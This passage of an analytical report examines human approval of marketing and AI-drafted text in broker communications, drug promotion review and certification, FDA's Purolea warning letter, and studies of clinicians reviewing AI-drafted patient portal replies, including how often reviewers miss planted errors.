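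The main objection is that firms, which profit from fast distribution, would decide which of their own material can skip prior approval. FINRA would normally learn of misclassified material only through an examination, a filing or a complaint. However, Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* notes that the proposal contains no safe harbour. A firm would remain fully liable for a misleading piece it had classed as low-risk, and FINRA could question its procedures as well as the text. That gives firms a reason to classify material carefully, but liability takes effect only after investors have seen it.

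A coalition of state regulators has urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public, according to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026), published three days after comments closed on 11 September. This is consistent with earlier letters from the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators. NASAA (2025) argued that any modernisation of FINRA's rules should be narrow and put investor protection first, and warned that AI can hallucinate. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, accepted that FINRA could improve its rules but also said that modernisation must strengthen investor protection (PIABA, 2025). Both letters predate Notice 26-14 and do not address its terms.

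The proposal has not changed the rule, which still requires a principal's prior approval. To amend the rule, FINRA would have to file an amendment with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees FINRA, and obtain the SEC's approval. As of early November 2026, FINRA does not appear to have filed one.

The SEC did approve a different amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*, it will let brokers present projected performance and targeted returns under certain conditions, starting on a date FINRA has not yet set. Firms will need written procedures to ensure that a projection suits its intended audience's likely finances and objectives, and must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations. Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA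 Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) adds that firms must keep records of each projection's source, and that the amendment does not cover back-tested performance, which is calculated by applying a strategy to past data.

State regulators and investor advocates had also objected to that amendment. NASAA (2026) would not support it without better safeguards for retail investors, and PIABA (2026) opposed it. The amendment doesn't change the approval requirement, but it makes the principal's job harder. A ban on projections is easy to apply, but a principal reviewing a permitted projection has to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether the audience can understand them. If FINRA also adopts Notice 26-14, each firm will decide whether a principal makes that judgement before or after the projection goes out. The sixth factor, performance data, would be a reason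 to require it before.

### The United Kingdom's rule on financial promotions

British law places the approval duty on firms rather than on a named class of supervisor. With some exemptions, Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits a business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless it is an authorised firm or an authorised firm has approved the content. Since February 2024, an authorised firm has also generally needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. It doesn't need this permission for companies in its own group or for its appointed representatives.

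An authorised firm that issues its own promotions needs no outside approval under section 21. It must comply with the regulator's content rules and maintain systems and controls for doing so. This is closer to what FINRA now proposes than to the current Rule 2210. The British approval requirement is strictest for businesses that the regulator does not otherwise supervise, whereas FINRA's applies to the regulated firm's own marketing.

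## Pharmaceuticals: medical, legal and regulatory review

British financial law makes a firm responsible for its promotions but lets the firm choose which employee approves them. The British drug industry's own code is stricter for prescription medicines and requires a named doctor or pharmacist to certify each promotional item. In the United States, a drug company can usually release an advertisement before any regulator has reviewed it. Companies in both countries put their material through medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review, an internal process in which specialists in the three fields examine and approve each piece before release.

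### One email through the gate

Suppose a drug company's marketing team asks a language model to write an email to heart specialists about a drug that prevents strokes. The draft claims that the drug "halves the risk of stroke" and is "safe for long-term use". The team attaches a source to each claim, usually a clinical trial or a passage from the drug's label, and submits the draft for review. The label is the regulator-approved document that states what the drug is for, how to use it and what its risks are.

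The medical reviewer, often a doctor or pharmacist, compares the claims with the evidence. In the trial, 2 in 100 patients on placebo had a stroke, against 1 in 100 on the drug, so "halves" is arithmetically correct. But the Code of Practice of the ABPI (2024), the trade association for British drug companies, forbids companies from citing a relative risk (the 50% reduction) without the absolute risk (a fall of one percentage point). The Code also bans the word "safe" without qualification. Companies have based claims on published papers with faulty arithmetic or statistics, so the Code requires a statistical appraisal before a company uses figures from such papers, even if it cites them correctly.

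The legal reviewer looks for anything that could lead to a lawsuit or complaint, such as a remark that disparages a competitor's product or an image the company has no right to use. The regulatory reviewer compares the email with the label and checks that the required safety information is present and up to date. Reviewers who see only the model's text can't judge the layout, which also matters. *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration office that oversees prescription drug promotion, explains that an advertisement may be misleading if it makes the drug's side effects much less prominent or readable than its benefits.

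Some of the work in medical, legal and regulatory review is clerical. Veeva (2025), which sells software for managing these reviews, lists checks for broken links between claims and references, missing annotations, expired material and incomplete forms. These faults are easy to define, and two reviewers would usually agree on them.

A reviewer who compares each sentence of an advertisement with its source could easily miss a misleading overall impression. In December 2025 FDA wrote to Karuna Therapeutics, part of Bristol Myers Squibb, about two such impressions in a television advertisement for its schizophrenia drug Cobenfy. According to the law firm Sheppard's *FDA Continues Crack Down On DTC Advertising* (2026), the advertisement showed a patient surrounded by the names of symptoms, including voices and delusions but also low motivation and lack of emotion, and then claimed overall improvement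 "across a range of schizophrenia symptoms". The trials had measured a total symptom score. FDA objected that they were not designed to show an effect on negative symptoms, such as low motivation and lack of emotion, and that an on-screen explanation did not correct the impression. It also objected to the line "If you still have symptoms", because "still" could imply that the drug works where others have failed, which the trials had not tested.

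When reviewers find a problem, the marketing team revises the piece and sends it back, sometimes several times. In the stroke example, the corrected email gives both risks, drops "safe" and moves the main side effects up beside the benefit. The company then needs final sign-off on the version it will send. In Britain the Code governs who signs off, and in the United States the company decides.

### From new claims to reused text

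Companies usually set review tiers by how far a piece departs from text they have already approved. Kurne, for example, sorts drug promotion into new, adapted and purely localised content. A new claim, comparison or set of trial data goes to all reviewers. For purely localised content, Kurne proposed in pharmaphorum that software apply two lists of rules, "mandatory" and "good to have".

Reuse works better if writers can find the approved text. pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* attributes many faulty drafts to approved messages being scattered across shared drives, email chains and senior employees' memories, where neither writers nor models can reliably use them. One remedy is a library of short approved statements, which some marketers call atomic content. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Virginia Foley,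 chief executive of the consultancy Compliance Forward, assembles such statements into emails, social media posts and television advertisements. Foley described regulatory teams as "drowning" in material while their budgets stay flat.

Individually approved statements can still combine into a piece that reviewers would reject. A library of 20 statements yields 4,845 different sets of four, before anyone chooses an order or layout, and some of those sets will contain three benefits and no risk. The company therefore also needs rules for assembly, such as requiring every benefit statement to appear with its matching risk statement, and reviewers need to see a sample of finished pieces.

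Reused text can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If the regulator adds a warning to the label, an email approved last year still matches its approved version, so a tier based on similarity would pass it. The Code limits this risk by requiring companies to recertify material in use at least every two years. A label change is a better trigger for recertification than a fixed interval, which could leave material without the new warning in circulation for up to two years.

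The Code has its own tiers, based on the purpose of the material. Companies must certify promotional material, educational material about diseases or medicines for patients and the public, and items that support patients in their treatment. Press releases, corporate advertising and replies to unsolicited enquiries need only an "examination" by a signatory or another appropriately qualified person, who doesn't have to be a doctor or pharmacist. A British company can therefore shorten its internal review of a reused promotional email, but must still have the email certified.

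### Certification in the United Kingdom

Under Clause 8 of the Code, a company may not issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". That person must be a registered medical practitioner or a UK-registered pharmacist, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use. The company must give its signatories' names and qualifications in advance to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the government regulator, and to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which administers the Code.

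The signatory certifies that they believe the piece complies with the advertising regulations and the Code, is not inconsistent with the drug's authorisation and official summary, and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. This is more specific than the approval record FINRA requires of brokers, which holds a name and a date. The certificate is evidence that someone took responsibility, but a company could hold a perfect set of certificates from a signatory who barely read the material.

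The signatory must not be the person who developed the piece. A doctor who writes the prompt for an AI draft, picks the best of five outputs and edits it has arguably developed the piece, so a colleague should certify it.

Requiring signatories to certify the final form prevents a common problem, in which reviewers approve one version and the company publishes another. If a signatory certifies an electronic file for printing, someone qualified must examine and sign the printed version before use. The rules are looser for websites because their content moves around. The signatory must ensure that dynamic content complies as a standalone item and consider the context in which it appears, but doesn't have to certify every possible combination. This works for a page assembled from approved statements, but is much harder to apply to promotional text that a model writes afresh for each visitor,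 because the signatory has no final form to examine beforehand.

The PMCPA's guidance, last revised in June 2025, confirms that a company remains fully responsible for compliance when it uses AI to support it, and that requirements such as certification "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI" (PMCPA, 2025). Software may therefore help the signatory but not replace them. If AI is relevant to a complaint, the panel that rules on it may consider how the company governs its use of AI. The guidance sets no minimum for what the human must do, so it is unclear how much checking a signatory may delegate to software. This may not be settled until the next edition of the Code, which the PMCPA expects to begin discussing with the industry in late 2026, with most of the work to follow in 2027.

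### Submission in the United States

American companies must send FDA a copy of each promotional piece for most prescription drugs, with Form 2253, when they first use it. This only notifies FDA, and the company doesn't wait for an answer. FDA requires advance approval only in rare cases, such as when it takes action against a company that has broken the rules.

The timetable for submitting promotional material is stricter for drugs with accelerated approval, which FDA grants on earlier or less direct evidence of benefit. According to FDA's *Submitting Biologics Advertising Promotional Labeling*, while FDA is still reviewing the drug, the company must submit all the material it plans to use in the first 120 days on the market. After those 120 days, it must submit each piece at least 30 days before first use. According to slides by FDA (2019), advance submission also applies to drugs approved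 without human trials of effectiveness because such trials would be unethical or impracticable.

RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a 2007 law that lets FDA require companies to submit television drug advertisements at least 45 days before broadcast. In 2012 draft guidance, FDA said it planned to use this power for a significant number of advertisements. The British Code has no equivalent provision because companies there may not advertise prescription medicines to the public, except in vaccination and similar campaigns that health ministers have approved.

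A company can also voluntarily ask FDA for its opinion. For the main launch material of a new drug, FDA takes five business days to check that the submission is complete and shows the source of each claim, then aims to reply within 45 calendar days. To qualify, the material must stick to the label, the main trials and publications directly related to them. Claims that go further may need other FDA experts, whose time doesn't count towards the 45 days, so a company that wants a quick opinion has a reason to keep its claims close to the label.

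None of these submission rules requires a doctor or any other qualified person to approve a piece before the public sees it. American companies run MLR review because they are liable for what they publish, and they decide who takes part.

| | United Kingdom, ABPI Code | United States, FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval before release | A doctor or UK-registered pharmacist certifies the final form | The company decides who approves |
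| Regulator's access to the piece | The company keeps it and produces it on request | The company submits it at first use, or earlier for some drugs |
| Repeat review | At least every two years while in use | The company decides |
| Guidance on AI in promotion | AI alone cannot fulfil the certification requirement | None as of March 2026 |

The last row is based on a conference talk by Jason Cober, who spent 17 years at FDA, eight of them as lead project manager in its promotion office. Eglovitch reports that Cober said no FDA guideline covers AI in drug promotion and that companies have to infer the agency's position. FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI concerns drug development, and the agency does not appear to have issued anything on AI in promotion since the talk. The law firm Polsinelli's *FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (2026) describes FDA's plans to find violations with AI tools, so software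 may check a published advertisement more consistently than the company's reviewers did.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA has been much more explicit about AI in manufacturing. In October 2025 its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make and check each batch. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c), a manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA found in its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), that the company had violated this rule by failing to review the AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance.

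The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its process, that is, showing that it reliably yields a product of the right quality. The company said it did not know this was required because the AI agent, in FDA's retelling, "never told you it was required". If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

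An FDA warning letter marked the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not read the letter as a sign that the agency opposes AI. That seems right, since FDA allows future use on the condition of human review.

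The case is poor evidence about the quality of AI drafts. Investigators saw insects and filth in the facility, the company released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company would probably have failed the inspection even if people had written its procedures.

These were also internal manufacturing documents, not published content, and 21 CFR 211.22(c) does not govern advertising. The reasoning still applies because the company is responsible for the document in both settings, regardless of who or what drafted it. The missing validation step is the more useful lesson for reviewers, because it shows that a person who checks only what the model wrote will not find a requirement that the model left out. To catch a missing warning in an email about a drug, the reviewer has to compare the draft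 with a list of required content taken from the label and the rules.

The letter also shows an oddity in American law. A qualified person must approve the procedure for mixing a batch of tablets, but FDA's submission rules don't require a qualified person to approve the tablets' advertisements.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The most direct figures on MLR review come from AITHENA, a company that sells AI for such reviews. Its co-founders, William McCully and Hank Du, presented them at an industry conference in 2026. The organiser, Reuters Events, used generative AI to turn the transcript into an article, *From constraint to capability*.

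| AITHENA's figures | Human reviewers | AITHENA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Average catch rate | 70% | 95% |
| Worst-case catch rate | 37% | 91% |
| Residual errors per 100, average | 30 | 5 |
| Residual errors per 100, worst case | 63 | 9 |
| Precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) | Higher, no figure given | Lower, no figure given |

AITHENA does not appear to have published the study. The article omits the number of reviewers, documents and errors, and doesn't explain who decided what counted as an error. That decision could determine the result. Software that checks for missing dates and outdated safety text would do well on a test made up mostly of those errors, but the ranking might have been different on a test full of problems like the word "still" in the Cobenfy advertisement. AITHENA also has an obvious interest in the outcome, though it volunteered that people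 were more precise.

The system's practical value is hard to judge without a precision figure. If a draft held 20 errors and the system found 19 of them at a precision of 50%, a reviewer would have to examine 38 flags. At 10%, the reviewer would have to examine 190 and might start dismissing them unread. Du claims that people using AI give the best reviews, which is plausible, but the article reports no catch rate for the two together.

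The article attributes the 37% figure to mental overload, but a worst result this low can also arise by chance. A reviewer who always has a 70% chance of catching any given error, and who reviews 20 batches with ten errors in each, has about a 62% chance of catching four or fewer in at least one batch, even without fatigue. Chance would explain much less if the batches were larger. Without the batch sizes, nobody outside AITHENA can tell which explanation fits.

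Its claims about speed need similar care. In an earlier talk, summarised in Reuters Events' *Break the approval bottleneck with AI accelerated content activation*, the founders put the average approval time at 15 days and the saving in total review time at 90%, or about 75 hours per item. The later article converts 75 hours to 9.4 days, which is 63% of 15 days. The 90% must therefore be a share of some other total, perhaps hours of work excluding waiting time.

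British complaint rulings are independent evidence that faulty material gets through review, but they don't show how often. McCully told the 2026 audience that nearly 75% of recent cases arose from problems MLR review should have caught, including unsubstantiated claims, missing mandatory information and out-of-date prescribing information, but he did not list the cases. The firmer totals in the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* show that the authority received 262 complaints in 2025 and sent 39% of them to its panel. Among the cases from complaints received in 2024, 58% ended in a ruling of at least one breach of the Code, down from 65% the year before.

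These rulings are reasonably good evidence that the faults were real. The complainant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, and the parties accepted or the appeal board upheld 98% of the 2025 rulings. When the panel finds a certified piece misleading, a doctor or pharmacist had signed to certify their belief that it was not. But the 58% is not a failure rate for certification, because complaints also concern activities such as meetings and cover only material that someone noticed and objected to. No one publishes the number of items that companies certify, so there is no total against which to judge the number of faulty pieces. Under a pilot policy from June 2025, the PMCPA also normally declines complaints about material last used more than two years ago, so some errors that surface late will never appear in the figures.

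A company in breach must stop using the material, promise to take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach and pay a charge. The appeal board can also order it to recover the material, issue a corrective statement or undergo an audit.

Counts of US enforcement actions are an even less useful measure of review. Polsinelli notes that FDA once issued more than a hundred warning letters a year over misleading drug advertisements, later issued only a few, and then sent nearly 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of notices in its 2025 campaign. Most of those went to compounding pharmacies, medical spas and telehealth platforms. These swings reflect FDA's effort far more than any change in how well drug companies check their material.

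Individual letters are more informative. The law firm AGG's *Don't Stop Me Now* points out that in some of the 2026 cases, FDA had already raised its concerns with the company, in correspondence or advisory comments, and the company had not addressed them in its material. These cases count as misses even though the problem was found before release, because the catch rate covers dealing with an error as well as finding it.

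In other cases, people who know the rules disagree about whether there was an error. Mondaq's *What To Watch* (2026) discusses letters about the slogans "turn the page", for Sobi's drug Vonjo, and "Live Lighter", for Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy. FDA thought that "Live Lighter", together with the rest of the advertisement, suggested this form of the drug was an advance over similar products. The article's author, a lawyer, calls that logic thin and open to attack. A reviewer who approved "Live Lighter" may well have considered it carefully and judged it lawful. A test with known errors can measure how often reviewers spot a missing warning, but it can't score their decisions on a slogan like that because there is no agreed answer.

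## Healthcare: AI-drafted messages that a clinician signs

Drug companies rarely let outsiders see what their reviewers changed before publication, but hospitals keep much better records of a similar approval step. Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app linked to the hospital's electronic health record. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patients sent 153% more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), family physician Tim Burdick says the load can reach roughly 500 messages a week and keep doctors working until 9:30 at night.

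More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with patient portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software typically drafts a reply, and a clinician decides whether to send, edit or ignore it.

### How a draft becomes a reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 pilot at Stanford that shows the usual steps. When a message arrived, the hospital passed it to Epic, which makes its record system. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classed the message as a general question or as one about results, medications or paperwork, and each category had its own prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote a reply from that category's prompt, the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit.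 The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start with the draft and another to start a blank reply, and no reply went to the patient until the clinician sent it.

UC San Diego used the same vendor's tool. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* that drafts there typically appeared within a minute. In one case, the draft told a patient with a sore elbow that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the opening sentence, which was about the patient's knee, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

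By default, San Diego's replies also included a line stating that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" a partly automatic message. The software added this line to the draft before any review, so a physician who sent the draft unchanged would have falsely told the patient that it had been edited.

Clinician review of AI-drafted messages is probably the best-measured form of human approval for generated text, because the record system stores the draft, the reply and the time of each click. Researchers can use this data to calculate how often clinicians use the drafts, how much they change them and how long they take. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages rather than live ones.

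Unlike the other approval steps in this report, a clinician's sign-off releases text to one patient rather than to the public, so the hospital knows whom to contact about a mistake. But a single mistake can kill, and no other readers will see the message and catch it. A patient who is wrongly reassured has little reason to question the message.

### What twenty doctors missed

Logs record what clinicians did with a draft, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing which drafts were wrong. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated an inbox and put errors in it. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" the replies.

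Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach virus.

The results below come from Medical Economics, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and the medical reference service epocrates, which each summarize the study.

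| Result | Physicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Failed to deal adequately with a given error | 13 to 15 |
| Sent a given faulty draft without any edits | 7 to 9 (35 to 45%) |
| Dealt with all four errors | 1 |
| Found the drafts helpful | 19 |
| Trusted the drafts | 18 |
| Thought the drafts were safe to use | 15 |

On average, each physician caught about one-third of the faulty drafts. In the invented example of tiered review, a catch rate that low would raise the expected loss in the high-risk drafts from 100 units to about 667.

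The table also shows that editing a draft is poor evidence that a physician checked it properly. For each faulty draft, between four and eight physicians changed something but left the error in place. A hospital that used edits to measure review would have recorded these drafts as properly reviewed.

The physicians' confidence also did not reflect their performance. Fifteen of the 20 told the researchers after the exercise that the drafts were safe to use, but only one of the 20 had corrected all four errors. At least 14 of those 15 had therefore sent a fictitious patient a reply with a significant error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, which is one of several psychological explanations for such misses.

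The study was small, so its miss rates are imprecise. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 41% to 85%. The participants all came from one hospital system. The researchers chose the errors, so the study doesn't show how often real drafts contain them. The physicians may have read less carefully than usual because no patient could be harmed, or more carefully because researchers would examine their replies.

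Every physician also worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistakes without them. A physician writing from scratch could not have copied the draft's typo, but might well have missed the blood clot. The study is therefore good evidence that a qualified doctor doing an ordinary review can miss most of the serious errors in a set of drafts, but much weaker evidence of how often errors get through in a real clinic.

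### Whose judgement the patient receives

An earlier experiment suggests that a draft can change a doctor's advice even when the doctor edits it. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 100 scenarios in which cancer patients asked about symptoms, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

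The oncologists judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was, as were two of the drafts in Biro's simulation. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in clinical content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell a patient to come in, and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care.

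Agreement between doctors on clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Greater consistency would be an improvement if the drafts were right. But the rise also suggests that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, which would mean that much of the judgement in the messages they signed wasn't theirs.

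The method of editing may also matter. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors, probably because each instruction produces a new draft that the doctor has to reread in full to find what else has changed.

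### The Dartmouth estimate of editing effort

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied editing on a much larger scale, but they did not observe any actual editing. They used 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies, involving 10,105 patients, from the portal of Dartmouth Health, a rural health system. They trained models on 144,000 of these pairs and built their tests from the remaining 2,000.

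No clinician edited a draft in the study. The researchers instead compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and estimated what that clinician would have had to change. A judge model took the clinician's reply one sentence at a time and looked for the same content in the draft. Content in both counted as a match, a sentence missing from the draft counted as an addition, and whatever remained in the draft counted as a deletion. From these counts come three numbers:

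Share of the draft kept = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

Share of the reply covered = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

Edit score = 2 × kept × covered ÷ (kept + covered)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. The clinician keeps 20% of the draft, the draft covers 40% of the reply, and the edit score is 0.27. The researchers interpret this score as an expected 27% reduction in editing, if adding and deleting take equal effort.

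The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 after the researchers gave it a description of what clinicians' replies usually contain. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.25 after special training. On this measure, even the best drafts would leave clinicians with about three-quarters of the editing. The commercial models' scores come from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers did not send real messages to those models.

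A low score doesn't always mean a bad draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians evidently differ so much in what they write that a competent colleague's answer would need as much editing as Gemini's. The score also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. A draft with one fatal mistake could score well if the rest closely matched the clinician's reply, while a safe draft that made different points would score badly.

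Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, goes further than the paper. It describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, although the researchers note that their hospital network did not allow their models in live messaging. It also warns that doctors may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but lists measuring actual editing time as future work. Burdick, a co-author, guesses that clinicians would gain much from a draft only if they had to change less than 30% of it, and that changing 75% may be more work than starting afresh.

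The finding about what the drafts left out is more useful for an approval gate. The table compares the share of replies containing each kind of content for clinicians and for three small models that had received no special training or guidance.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
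| Medical planning, such as tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians often asked for more information, whereas the models almost always gave an answer. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only what the draft says can miss what it leaves out, whether that is a question like this one or a warning in a drug company's email. The reviewer therefore has to think about the patient's message independently of the draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

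Training the small models on examples built around the kinds of content clinicians use helped considerably. The share of drafts with symptom questions rose from 2% to 29%, and the share with medical assessments fell from 89% to 28%.

### From the first pilots to routine use

Later studies have only partly changed the pattern set by the live deployments of 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks. The clinicians used 20% of the available drafts on average, while clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44%. The time clinicians spent on messages did not change significantly. They reported less mental load and exhaustion afterwards, though only 73 completed both surveys and the pilot had no control group.

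Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 physicians who volunteered to use the AI drafting tool with 70 who lacked it. They found that the tool increased reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer, with no significant change in the time spent writing. Reading should take longer if physicians are checking the drafts, since they have two texts to read. But the times were short. In the group that received the tool first, physicians typically spent about half a minute reading before they began a reply, and about another minute before they sent it. These medians cover all replies, including those written without a draft.

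More recent studies report some savings. NYU researchers found that drafts cut clinicians' response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, although reviewing and editing might offset the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a 2026 study at Columbia University's medical centre, where patients' wait for an answer was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool, but 8.6% longer overall after the hospital introduced it.

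Both figures can be true if clinicians mostly use drafts for messages that are quick to answer anyway. The 29.5% would then reflect the choice of messages more than the help the drafts gave. The study can't separate these effects because it was retrospective, as Overton (2026) points out in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*. The study also found no meaningful drop in after-hours work.

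Clinicians can reject a bad draft by ignoring it, so low use does not necessarily mean that review has failed. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) examined drafts from routine care at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used 132 of the 1,570 drafts in the sample, or 8%. An AI checker flagged 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded.

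Clinicians may have recognised the worse drafts and discarded them, or hard questions may have both produced more errors and needed a personal answer regardless of the draft. Either way, the drafts they chose still had about one flagged error for every four drafts before editing. The true number may be higher, because in a set of 100 messages a physician found errors in 57 drafts and the checker in only 36. The 57 is not a normal error rate, since the researchers chose half the set from drafts the checker had flagged.

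Models have improved since then, but perhaps less in correctness, which matters most to a reviewer. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems that a hospital ran itself, using 51 patient messages. Clinicians rated the hospital's drafts higher and thought they would need less editing. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. Some clinical recommendations still caused concern, and the researchers concluded that people must review the drafts before sending them. If fluency improves faster than accuracy, the remaining errors will be harder to notice.

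### California's choice between review and a label

California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, gives healthcare providers a reason to have someone review these messages but doesn't require it. When a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, according to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024). Audio messages need a spoken disclaimer at the start and end, and videos must display one throughout.

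Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message, under the California Health and Safety Code's *Section § 1339.75*. The law does not cover messages about matters such as appointments and billing, as explained in Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024). Amendments clarified both limits shortly before the bill passed, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The board has jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law, while licensed clinics and facilities face separate enforcement under the state's health code.

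The law in effect creates three tiers:

| Message | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Appointments, billing and other non-clinical matters | Nothing |
| Clinical information, reviewed by a licensed or certified provider | Nothing further |
| Clinical information, not reviewed by such a provider | A disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human |

A message qualifies for the exemption if a doctor reviews it, but not if the only reviewer is an office assistant without a licence or certificate, however careful. The exemption's wording sets no minimum time or standard for the review. A physician who read one of Biro's faulty drafts, noticed nothing and sent it unchanged would apparently qualify, and the patient would receive the error without any warning that AI had written it. Because the law accepts review in place of the label, patients' protection depends on how good the review is. The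 European Union has a similar exemption for certain published texts.

Patients seem to want both review and disclosure. In interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical centre, nearly all insisted on review by a clinician, and most also wanted to know when AI had drafted a message, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. San Diego's default line meets both wishes and goes beyond what California requires for reviewed messages, but the software adds it even when the review was poor.

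### Which messages get a draft

Health systems have mostly tiered messages by which ones the software may draft, not by how closely a clinician must read the draft. San Diego's pilot allowed drafts for refills, test results, paperwork and general questions. Stanford used almost the same categories, but only to determine which prompt the model received. A clinician had to handle every draft the same way, whether it concerned a form or a worrying test result.

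Sorting messages by topic is also an unreliable way to judge risk. A patient who asks for a refill may mention chest pain in the last line. If a classifier files that message under medications, where the clinician expects only routine requests, it has misrouted the message. Stanford required a clinician to send every reply, so someone still had a chance to notice the chest pain.

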